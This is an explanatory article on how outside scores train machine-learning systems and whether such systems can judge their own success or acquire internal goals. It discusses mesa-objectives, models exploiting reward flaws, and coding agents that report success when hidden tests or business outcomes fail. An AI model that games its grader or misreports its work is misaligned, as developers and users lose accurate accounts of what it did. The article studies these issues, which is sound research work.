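# Whether a machine-learning system can evaluate its own success, and what training by an outside score implies about its goals

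## What training changes, and three meanings of success

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. These numbers are the system's *weights*, and a large language model has billions of them. The *model* (or *policy*, when the output is a choice of action) is the network of calculations that uses the weights to turn an input into an output. *Training* is the process of adjusting the weights. *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* (Halberstadt, 2021) describes it as a loop in which the system performs a task, a function evaluates the outcome, and a procedure adapts the system so that it would do better by that evaluation. Usually the model only performs the task, and other software evaluates the outcome and adapts the model. This leaves open whether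 such a system can tell that it has succeeded, and whether it aims at success at all.

### A coding model and its hidden tests

A coding model, which reads and edits software, might receive a real bug report about SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for a number x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function misses it, for example when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17.

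The model receives the complaint and a copy of the project from before the repair. It can search the files, edit them and run any tests the copy already contains. When it stops, its edits make up a *patch*. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at Amazon, where 122 training runs for coding models took place in two weeks. The training program extracts the patch, applies it to the project in a separate sealed-off environment and runs a set of tests there. It then sends the result to the learner, the part that changes the model's weights. The model has no access to these tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model's copy of the project does not include the grading tests, so the model "can neither observe nor influence" the grading.

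The designers choose how test results become a score. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a patch scores 1 if it passes every required test, meaning every test the repair should make pass, and breaks none that passed before. Otherwise it scores 0. An attempt that fails for outside reasons, such as an environment that doesn't start, gets no score and doesn't affect the weights. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* gives partial credit. Its score is the share of required tests that the patch makes pass, minus the share of previously passing tests that it breaks, plus a bonus for a complete repair. A patch that passes one of three required tests and breaks nothing scores one third under the partial-credit rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

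The model never receives the score. Training shifts its weights slightly, and its next attempt starts without any record of the last one or how it scored. The main point of *Models Don't Get Reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that the model "never 'sees' the reward". That is true of the common methods of training language models, but not of every design. Decision Transformers, for instance, take a reward figure as part of their input, and many systems train a second network, a critic, to predict reward. Even a model that never receives its score can read the output of any test it runs for itself.

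Whatever computes the score is the *grader*. It may be a test suite, as here, or a reference answer, a person or another model. Where no test can settle the matter, as when two explanations are both correct and one is clearer, developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices to put a number on an output. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model assigns scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 is

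P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices well, its scores are used in place of human judgement during training.

In reinforcement learning, where a system makes attempts and a grader scores them, as with the SymPy patch, the outside score is called the *reward*. In supervised learning, where the training data contain the desired output, it is called the *loss*. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, so lower is better. A coding model usually goes through supervised training first. It predicts the text of existing solutions piece by piece, and the loss is high wherever it gave the actual next piece a low probability. Here too, people decide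 which pieces count. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open account of how an Amazon team trained a model, reports that the team included 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion pieces of text in the loss, leaving out such things as users' messages and the output of tools.

In evolutionary search, the score is called *fitness*. A program makes many variants of a system, scores them, and creates the next generation from the best ones. One could train the coding model this way by randomly altering copies of its weights and keeping the copies whose patches pass the most tests. Supervised and reinforcement learning more often compute a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the score.

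After training, the weights normally stay fixed when a developer gives the model a new complaint, and often nobody has written hidden tests for the repair. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a trained system's output no longer depends directly on the score used to train it. Past scores affect the output only through their effect on the weights.

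### Three things called success

Someone who asks whether the SymPy patch succeeded may want to know whether the grader gave it a high score, whether it does what people wanted, or whether the model would give it a high probability of being right. The three answers often agree, but any two can differ.

On this task, the score did not match what people wanted. The original human repair dealt with three complaints, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Under the all-or-nothing rule, such a patch scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing. The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repairs from open-source projects. OpenAI audited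 138 of these tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. The rate across all 500 is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks the model struggled with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken.

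A bad patch can also get a high score. If the hidden tests held only the example from the complaint, a patch that returned 0 only for those three numbers would pass, but the function would still be wrong for other multiples of p. Yan and colleagues found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified on which an empty patch passed, and removed those tasks before training. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a larger check in which researchers wrote stricter tests for the same benchmark, and 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches failed them. Stricter tests can be flawed too, and the researchers first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the original human repair.

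Most people want more from a repair than passing tests, even good ones. For its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault. This estimate accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had adopted. People's standard for a good repair is therefore somewhat imprecise, and a test suite gives a precise measure of only part of it.

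The third meaning of success is the model's own estimate, which it bases on the complaint, the code and any tests it ran, none of which contains the hidden result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and then asked a fresh copy of the same model how likely each patch was to succeed. One patch was meant to make a book identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online catalogue. The reviewing copy gave it an 85% chance. When the request included instructions to look for bugs, the estimate fell to 25%, with the explanation that a later step would drop the identifier from the output. The patch failed, and rewording the request had changed only the estimate, not the score. Some estimates were also too low, as 11% of those for patches that passed were below 30%.

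A model's own tests can mislead it in the same way. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding models extended a program over several stages. Of the stages that ended with the model's own test passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of those that ended with its own test failing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses the term "silent miss" for work that a model submits as finished and that fails hidden tests without the model learning of it. Models were given chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before, and completed 51% of the chains. The figure rose to 59% when, after each miss, the model was told only that verification had failed, which it had not detected itself, and was given one chance to repair the code.

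Finally, the estimate can differ from what people wanted even when every visible check passes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding model working in a company's business software. A misspelt field name produced an error message, but a breach of company policy did not. In one case the model wrote working code based on the assumption that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, which nothing in the records supported. The model almost always reported success, whether or not the business outcome was right.

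### Four places for an evaluator

An evaluator, in the broad sense of anything that ranks outcomes as better or worse, can sit in four places.

The standard for success can be outside the system altogether. For example, software developers wrote the hidden tests for the SymPy patch, and the same patch written by a person would get the same result. Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as the extreme case. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer compared possible caps and chose one that did, not because the cap compares anything itself.

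The evaluator can be part of the training program but not of the model that people eventually use. This is often true of reward models and critics. Both are learned networks that can rate outputs no person has looked at, but a company can release the coding model without them. So even if the training program could evaluate outputs, the released model may not be able to.

A model can have an estimate of its own success that it can report. Kaddour and colleagues elicited such estimates by asking for a probability. The model does not have to act on its estimate. A coding model might give its patch a 30% chance of working and submit it anyway, and some stages in *FeatureArc* did end with the model's own test failing.

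A standard of success can also be inside the model, which uses it to choose its actions. Suppose that the coding model, before writing anything, represents several possible repairs of `nthroot_mod`, ranks them by how well each would meet some standard, and writes the highest-ranked one. That standard is an *internal objective*. It might be that the hidden tests pass, that the function becomes correct, or something else, such as that the patch looks like those of experienced programmers. Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-objective", a term they apply only to a system that searches among possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

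Training a system with an outside evaluator does not necessarily give it an internal objective. Training on hidden tests could produce a model that compares repairs in the way just described. It could also produce a model that doesn't rank repairs at all but has learned a habit, such as adding a check for zero near the top of a function whenever a complaint mentions remainders. Both models might write the same patch and so get the same reward. For Hubinger and colleagues, the two differ in internal structure, which can't be determined from inputs and outputs alone. Researchers disagree about whether training makes one kind of model more likely than the other.

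Two questions apply to a system that has learned from an outside score. The first is whether it can tell if it has succeeded, either at passing the tests or at doing what people wanted. The second is whether it aims to succeed, and if so, whether by the grader's standard, the users', or some other that happened to go along with high scores in training. The answers can differ. A model might predict test results accurately but not use the predictions when it chooses what to write, or it might aim to write correct code but be poor at recognising it.

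## How selection and gradient descent assign success

A score affects a model only if some procedure uses it to change the model's weights. Most current language models get their weights from supervised learning and policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and researchers have recently revived evolutionary search for large models. A policy with only two weights is enough to work through all three methods by hand.

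This policy chooses between two actions, A and B. Its weights, h_A and h_B, act as preferences for the two actions, and the *softmax* formula turns them into a probability:

P(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B)).

P(A) depends only on the gap between the weights, h_A − h_B. A gap of 0 gives P(A) = 0.5, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.62 and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. Both weights start at 0. Action A earns a score of 1 and action B earns 0. For example, A might stand for a patch that passes the hidden tests and B for one that fails them.

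### Evolutionary search

In the simplest version of evolutionary search, the program copies whole models into the next generation in proportion to their fitness. Suppose that in a population of 100, 50 models always choose A and 50 always choose B. If the A-choosers have a fitness of 1 and the B-choosers 0, the next generation consists entirely of A-choosers. If the scores are 11 and 10, about 52 of the next 100 models choose A. In both cases, the make-up of the population changes, but no individual model changes its behaviour.

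*Evolution strategies*, the version now in use on language models, keeps one central model and blends the results from slightly altered copies back into it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

1. For each of N copies, the program draws a random number for every weight. It multiplies this list of numbers, ε, by a small constant σ and adds the result to the copy's weights.
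2. Each copy attempts the tasks, and a grader scores its answers.
3. The program converts each score to Z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of all the copies.
4. The program changes the central model's weights θ by the average of the random lists, weighted by Z: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ. The constant α sets the size of the step.

Suppose the program tries two copies of the two-action policy, one with a gap of +0.2 and one with a gap of −0.2. The first chooses A 55% of the time and the second 45%, so over many attempts their average scores are 0.55 and 0.45, which give Z values of +1 and −1. With α = 0.1, the central policy's gap moves from 0 to +0.1, and P(A) rises to 0.525. The worse copy contributes as much to this update as the better one, because the program moves the central policy away from the changes that lowered the score.

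The copies receive only the tasks. The score goes to the search program, which then removes the random changes and starts the next round.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They used only 30 copies per round, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. One model with 3 billion weights went from solving 10.0% of the puzzles to 60.5%. The best reinforcement-learning run on the same model reached 32.5%. Because evolution strategies need only one number per copy, they also suit scores that are hard to trace back through a network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them for a score that depends on how the model's answer to a question fits with its separate answer about its own knowledge.

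### Supervised learning

If the training data give A as the right action, the usual loss is −ln P(A), which is 0.69 when P(A) is 0.5. The training program then runs *backpropagation*, a calculation that starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. For the two-action policy, the result is a simple rule. Each weight changes by

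α × (1 − P(a)) if a is the right action, and by −α × P(a) if it is not.

With a learning rate α of 1, h_A rises by 0.5 and h_B falls by 0.5. The gap becomes 1, P(A) becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The steps get smaller as the policy improves. At P(A) = 0.99, h_A would rise by only 0.01.

The policy receives its ordinary input, and the training program holds the right answer and computes the loss. A language model in training never receives the loss either, but it does receive each right answer one step late, because each piece of text is first the target of a prediction and then part of the input for the next one.

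Supervised learning needs someone to supply the right output, but it works even when the model would almost never produce that output. If P(A) were 0.001, the rule would still raise h_A by 0.999.

### Policy-gradient reinforcement learning

With hidden tests, the training program has no right patch to compare with. It can only let the model write one and score it. A policy-gradient method samples an action, obtains its reward R, and changes each weight by

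α × (R − b) × (1 − P(a)) if a is the action it sampled, and by −α × (R − b) × P(a) if it is not.

The number b is a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, and R − b is the *advantage*. Apart from the factor (R − b), this is the supervised rule with the model's own action in place of the right answer. The training program works out which change in the weights would make the sampled action more likely, then multiplies that change by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward affects the size and direction of the weight change but is not an input to the policy.

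Starting from P(A) = 0.5 with a learning rate of 1, a single sample has these effects:

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | P(A) after sampling A | P(A) after sampling B | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 0.99998 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Without a baseline, the policy changes only when it samples A, because B's reward of 0 makes the update 0. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling B gives an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes B less likely and A more likely.

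Adding 10 to both rewards makes individual steps much noisier. Whichever action is sampled now gets a large boost, and one sample of B nearly eliminates A. The average change in the gap is still 0.5, because a constant c in the reward adds nothing on average. It adds c × (1 − P(a)) to the change in h_a when the policy chooses a, and −c × P(a) when it doesn't. The policy chooses a with probability P(a), so the average addition is c × P(a) × (1 − P(a)) − c × (1 − P(a)) × P(a) = 0. A baseline is a constant subtracted from the reward, so it reduces the noise without changing the average direction.

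A reward counts as success only if it exceeds the baseline. A reward of 10 discourages an action if the baseline is 10.5, and a reward of 0 encourages one if the baseline is −1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, uses the average reward of a group of the model's attempts as its baseline. As *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, the program samples several responses to the same prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight patches pass the hidden tests, the average is 0.25, and each passing patch has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing patch about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect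 on the weights.

Under a partial-credit rule, a patch that passes one of three required tests gets a positive advantage if the other patches in its group pass none, and a negative one if the others pass all three. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so when a patch passes, a pointless search of the wrong file becomes more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug. Only comparison over many attempts can distinguish the useful step from the pointless one.

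### The replicator equation

Biologists and game theorists have a standard model of selection in a large population. If a share p of the population plays A and the rest play B, with payoffs r_A and r_B, the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

This is the *replicator equation* for two strategies. A strategy spreads when it does better than the population's average, and it spreads in proportion to how common it already is. If p is instead the probability that a single policy chooses A, the equation looks much like a description of reinforcement learning. As in the policy-gradient rule, only the difference between the payoffs matters.

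The two are not quite the same. Averaged over samples and taken in very small steps, the ordinary policy gradient for the two-action policy gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(r_A − r_B).

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the ordinary gradient differs from the replicator equation by an extra factor of the action's own probability, which slows the learning of rare actions. If action A earns 1, action B earns 0 and P(A) starts at 1%, the replicator equation takes 4.6 units of time to bring P(A) to 50%, while the ordinary gradient takes about 54.

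Their example is a coin-matching game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A softmax policy gradient learned to play heads, which made tails so improbable that it was slow to switch. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

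Policy gradients do reduce to the replicator equation if the program uses the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how far the output probabilities move rather than how far the weights move. For a softmax policy with a separate weight for each action, this removes the extra factor. *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) proves a similar result for populations whose continuous traits follow a bell curve, where the replicator equation is also natural-gradient ascent on average fitness.

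The match breaks down in several ways for a language model. GRPO uses the ordinary gradient, takes steps of finite size and estimates each step from a few samples. A network also has no separate weight for each action, so its weights don't correspond to shares of a population. A single weight affects the probabilities of many outputs on many inputs, which means that encouraging one patch for SymPy also changes what the model writes for other projects.

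Selection and gradient descent also handle ties differently. Under the replicator equation, two strategies with equal payoffs keep the same ratio to each other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a policy that is a mixture of fixed behaviours, with a softmax deciding how often each one appears. They proved that under the ordinary gradient, behaviours with less than the highest reward die out, and that among those sharing the highest reward, whichever was more common at the start becomes even more common relative to the others.

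They then trained a small language model in a way that does resemble selection. The model first learned to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this stage the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B-labelled questions, which the grader never scored, fell from 40% to 0%.

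The original model had scored 65% before any of this training, so the reward added little knowledge about the questions and mainly changed which of two existing behaviours appeared. The case is artificial because the researchers had planted both behaviours, but it shows what selection inside a single network can look like.

### Where gradient descent differs from selection

In biological selection, many variants exist at once and some leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent changes a single model. Gradient descent also uses information that selection lacks. A breeder needs to know only which animals did well, while backpropagation calculates which direction of change in each weight would improve the score. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it can reach only weights connected to the current ones by a path of such steps.

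Some kinds of evolutionary search share these features. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a scheme that uses a single network rather than a population. A program proposes a small random change to all the weights, always keeps it if the loss falls, and keeps it with some probability if the loss rises. They proved that, as the changes become very small, on average the network follows gradient descent exactly, with random noise around that path. The program follows the slope of the loss without calculating it, because it accepts more of the changes that lower the loss. The result doesn't extend to more complicated schemes, such as those that alter the network's structure.

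The remaining difference is how much noise comes with the improvement, which is substantial in large models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same 4-billion-weight model with evolution strategies and with GRPO. When trained on Countdown alone, the model reached 75.1% accuracy with 100 rounds of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO, a much smaller difference than Qiu and colleagues had found on other models. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost untouched, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them.

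Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most changes to the weights have no effect on the task, so the scores contain no information about them, and the random numbers that the program averages in each round accumulate. The expected squared length of this drift is α²dT/N, for d weights, T rounds and N copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies), the formula gives a length of about 87, and the measured length was 87.28. So nearly all of the change was drift, and only a small part made the model better at Countdown.

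Researchers disagree about whether the drift does harm. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way progressively lost earlier skills, and attributes this to the size of the changes. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over four tasks, while under GRPO it rose slightly. Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and they think the earlier losses came from overfitting on small training sets.

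The training method also affects which correct answers a model can still produce. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO and evolution strategies by the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 is. GRPO improved single answers more on average. But in 15 of 18 comparisons after training on school mathematics problems, it left the model less likely than before to find a right answer in 16 or in 32 tries. Evolution strategies raised all three averages. A policy gradient directly encourages only answers that the model has just produced, and the model seldom produces rare ones. When a sampled answer does badly, the others become more likely, but by the rule above each gets a push in proportion to its current probability. Training therefore tends to favour answers that were already common, and rare correct ones can disappear.

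Evolution strategies also score many slightly altered copies of the central model, which favours weights that still do well when changed a little. Qiu and colleagues give this as the reason their models, when trained to give short answers, were less prone to exploit flaws in the reward than models trained by reinforcement learning. Training with the same grader on the same tasks can therefore produce models that behave differently, depending on the training method.

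### Selection or incentive

Sam Ringer argues in *Models Don't Get Reward* that people should think of reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentive. It is usually compared to teaching a dog to sit by giving it a biscuit. Ringer instead compares it to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. On this view, the training program uses reward to pick weights, and a model has no more reason to want reward than those dogs have to want biscuits.

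Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. Ringer's explanation is that "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so training selected for both. The result on ties in Barzdukas and colleagues' simplified model suggests that a head start might decide which tendency prevails.

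Critics answer that the dog with the biscuit is closer to a neural network than Ringer allows. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while its brain receives a signal from the tongue and nose. That signal triggers chemical changes in the connections between brain cells, which the dog doesn't perceive any more than a policy perceives a gradient. If being altered by an unseen process rules out learning from incentives, then dogs and people can't learn from them either. The model also keeps something from one attempt to the next. Its weights carry traces of past rewards, in the same way that a model trained on a sentence about Paris can later name the capital of France.

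This objection is right about the mechanism, but the dog also tastes the biscuit. It can remember the taste, notice what came before, and sit next time because it expects another biscuit. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward affects the policy only by changing its weights, and nothing in the next input records that the reward occurred.

The breeding comparison is also flawed, because a breeder chooses among dogs that already exist and doesn't need to know how their brains work. Gradient descent is more like taking one dog, working out which connections in its brain made it sit or not sit, and adjusting them all slightly. Breeding is a fair comparison for a population of copies, and perhaps for the model that contained both Alice and Bob, but a poor one for a network that gradually builds an ability it did not have.

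The flaw matters for Ringer's other main claim. Ringer imagines a model that chooses its actions by pursuing an internal goal closely matched to the reward, and writes that reinforcement learning will "obviously" exert selection pressure towards such a model. The model would score well, but gradient descent changes the weights in small steps rather than searching all possible models for the best scorer. If every small step from the current weights towards that model lowers the score, gradient descent will probably not get there.

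Training is also limited by what the model samples. If a coding model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying an excellent repair method, a thousand attempts will probably not include it, so the reward it would have earned has no effect on the weights. Ringer has since accepted the distinction, saying that "selection pressure" meant only that such a model would score highly, and that it is an open question whether training would produce it.

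Ringer's description of the mechanism survives these objections, at least for ordinary policy gradients. The reward multiplies a change to the weights, and using a reward in training is no evidence that the model is trying to obtain one. It does not follow that training tends to produce models with goals, which depends on what training can reach from the starting weights. Ringer also remarks that because the model never sees the reward, any goal it does learn will obviously be something other than getting more reward. That does not follow either, since people pursue things they will never perceive, such as a good reputation after death, and a model that has read about how developers grade coding models could in principle represent the grader's verdict without ever receiving it.

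## Evaluators built into learning systems

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the score affects the model only by changing its weights. A system trained this way can still have its own evaluator, because selection or gradient descent can shape an evaluator like any other component. Pain is a familiar example. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, a number the animal never receives, but an injured animal feels pain and learns to avoid what caused it.

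Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that at least one such evaluator must be inborn. To learn, an animal needs some way to tell better behaviour from worse. If it had to learn that too, it would need a second evaluator to guide the learning, and so on until it reached one it did not have to learn.

### Evolved evaluators

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited an evaluator. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in, and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. An action network turned the creature's inputs into a movement, and an evaluation network turned them into a number for how good the situation was. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and the action network learned from it. A move became more likely in similar situations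 if the number rose after it, and less likely if the number fell. A creature whose evaluation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 as it stepped towards a plant would learn to approach plants.

Creatures that ate enough and avoided carnivores reproduced without anyone scoring them, and their offspring inherited slightly altered copies of both networks. A creature could therefore do well because its inborn actions were good or because its evaluator taught it good ones.

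Populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests, so *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times. A run ended when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps.

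| Version | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The order matches the original, but the evolved evaluator accounts for little of the benefit. Creatures in the learning-only version inherited nothing, so selection could not have improved their evaluators, yet they lasted 109 steps longer than creatures with fixed random networks. Adding evolution extended survival by another 61 steps. Runs of 2,000 steps may be too short for selection to have much effect, since Ackley and Littman followed some populations for over three million.

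In those long runs they saw two further effects. Creatures that had to learn to approach plants gave way to descendants that did so from birth, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Selection also stopped weeding out bad evaluators once the inborn actions were good enough, an effect they called shielding. A system can therefore carry an evaluator that has become unreliable, as long as its behaviour no longer depends on it.

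Batali and Grundy note that Ackley and Littman made evaluation fairly easy by including the creature's own health and energy among the evaluator's inputs. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents no such information. In one of their simulated worlds, the state is a four-digit binary number and each action flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts one, and the rest add nothing. In some of the simulations, the agents evolved evaluators that judged the fitness effects of actions fairly accurately. These evaluators also had systematic distortions, which often made the agents behave better. Selection acts on an evaluator through the behaviour it produces, so it can favour a distorted evaluator over an accurate one if the distortion leads to better behaviour.

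### The best reward to learn from

A framework by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg makes this idea precise. It separates the fitness function F, which judges a whole lifetime, from the reward function r, which the agent learns from at each step. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function for an agent A as

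r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history that results when A, learning from r, lives in a world drawn at random from some range of worlds, and E is the average over worlds and histories. To find it, a search program picks a reward function, lets agents learn from it in many worlds, averages their fitness, and repeats this for other reward functions. One candidate is to reward fitness directly, so the best reward can't do worse than that. The experiments tested whether it can do better.

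*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a hungry-thirsty experiment in which an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends its hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1.0 for having just eaten. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04 when the agent was hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but agents with too large a penalty avoided thirst and ate too little.

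The boxes experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but the agent could eat it only in the step after opening the box, before the food escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best gave 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten and 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open and the agent was still hungry. Agents that learned from this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, while those rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the agents practised on empty ones and were ready when the food appeared.

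The largest gap came from a third experiment, in which a worm lies at the end of one of three corridors and the agent can see it only from there. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent builds a model of its world and makes a new plan at every step. Singh and colleagues found that over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms on average, an agent that moved at random caught 60.5, and the agent with the best reward caught 408.7. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not recently done in that place.

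Rewarding fitness failed here because the agent's model kept wrongly predicting worms where the agent had found them before, so the agent got stuck. A reward for novelty compensated for this by keeping it moving. In the other two experiments, the agents didn't live long enough to learn the best behaviour from food alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers can often get more of what they want by giving a limited agent a different goal from their own. A developer who wants patches that pass hidden tests might likewise do best to reward a model partly for reproducing the fault before editing anything, even if the tests give no credit for it.

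These experiments show that the reward a system learns from can differ from the score that selected it, and that the difference can be useful. They do not show that training creates an internal reward where there was none, because the researchers designed each agent to use a reward function and the search only chose which one.

It is also unclear whether such a reward counts as internal. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that an animal's reward signals all come from its own brain, even when food triggers them. One part of the brain sends the signal to the part that learns. By that standard, an animal contains its own grader, whereas the SymPy model's grader runs in a separate program that users never receive.

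### A learning signal with no reward function

Sheneman and Hintze (2017), in *Machine Learned Learning Machines*, left more of the evaluator to evolution. They used Markov Brains, networks of simple logic gates whose number, type and wiring are all encoded in a genome. Each agent had to reach a goal on a 64-by-64 grid, where an arrow on every tile showed the way. But the agent's four possible outputs corresponded to "forward", "left", "right" and "do nothing" in one of 24 arrangements, and the agent received no information about which arrangement applied or whether a move had been correct.

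The researchers made a new component available, the *feedback gate*. It stores the probability of each output given each input, and it has two extra inputs. A signal on one makes the gate more likely to repeat its recent choices, and a signal on the other makes it less likely to. These signals came from elsewhere in the agent's own brain, and evolution had to find wiring that sent them at useful moments.

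In 244 of 300 separate runs, each lasting 500,000 generations, agents evolved to use feedback gates. These agents made several mistakes early in life and then moved almost perfectly, and they did much worse when the researchers stopped their tables from changing. They reached the goal 5.33 times on average, compared with 4.89 for agents from the other 56 runs, which followed a fixed rule of repeating the last action if the arrow pointed straight ahead and turning otherwise. Selection by the same fitness score therefore produced some agents that judged their own moves and some that did not, with only a small difference in performance.

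### Critics in training

Gradient-based training can also produce an evaluator. In an *actor-critic* method, the training program trains two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the *critic*, or value function, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each step, the program calculates the *temporal-difference error*,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the critic's estimate before the step, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and r is any reward received in between. The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic expected.

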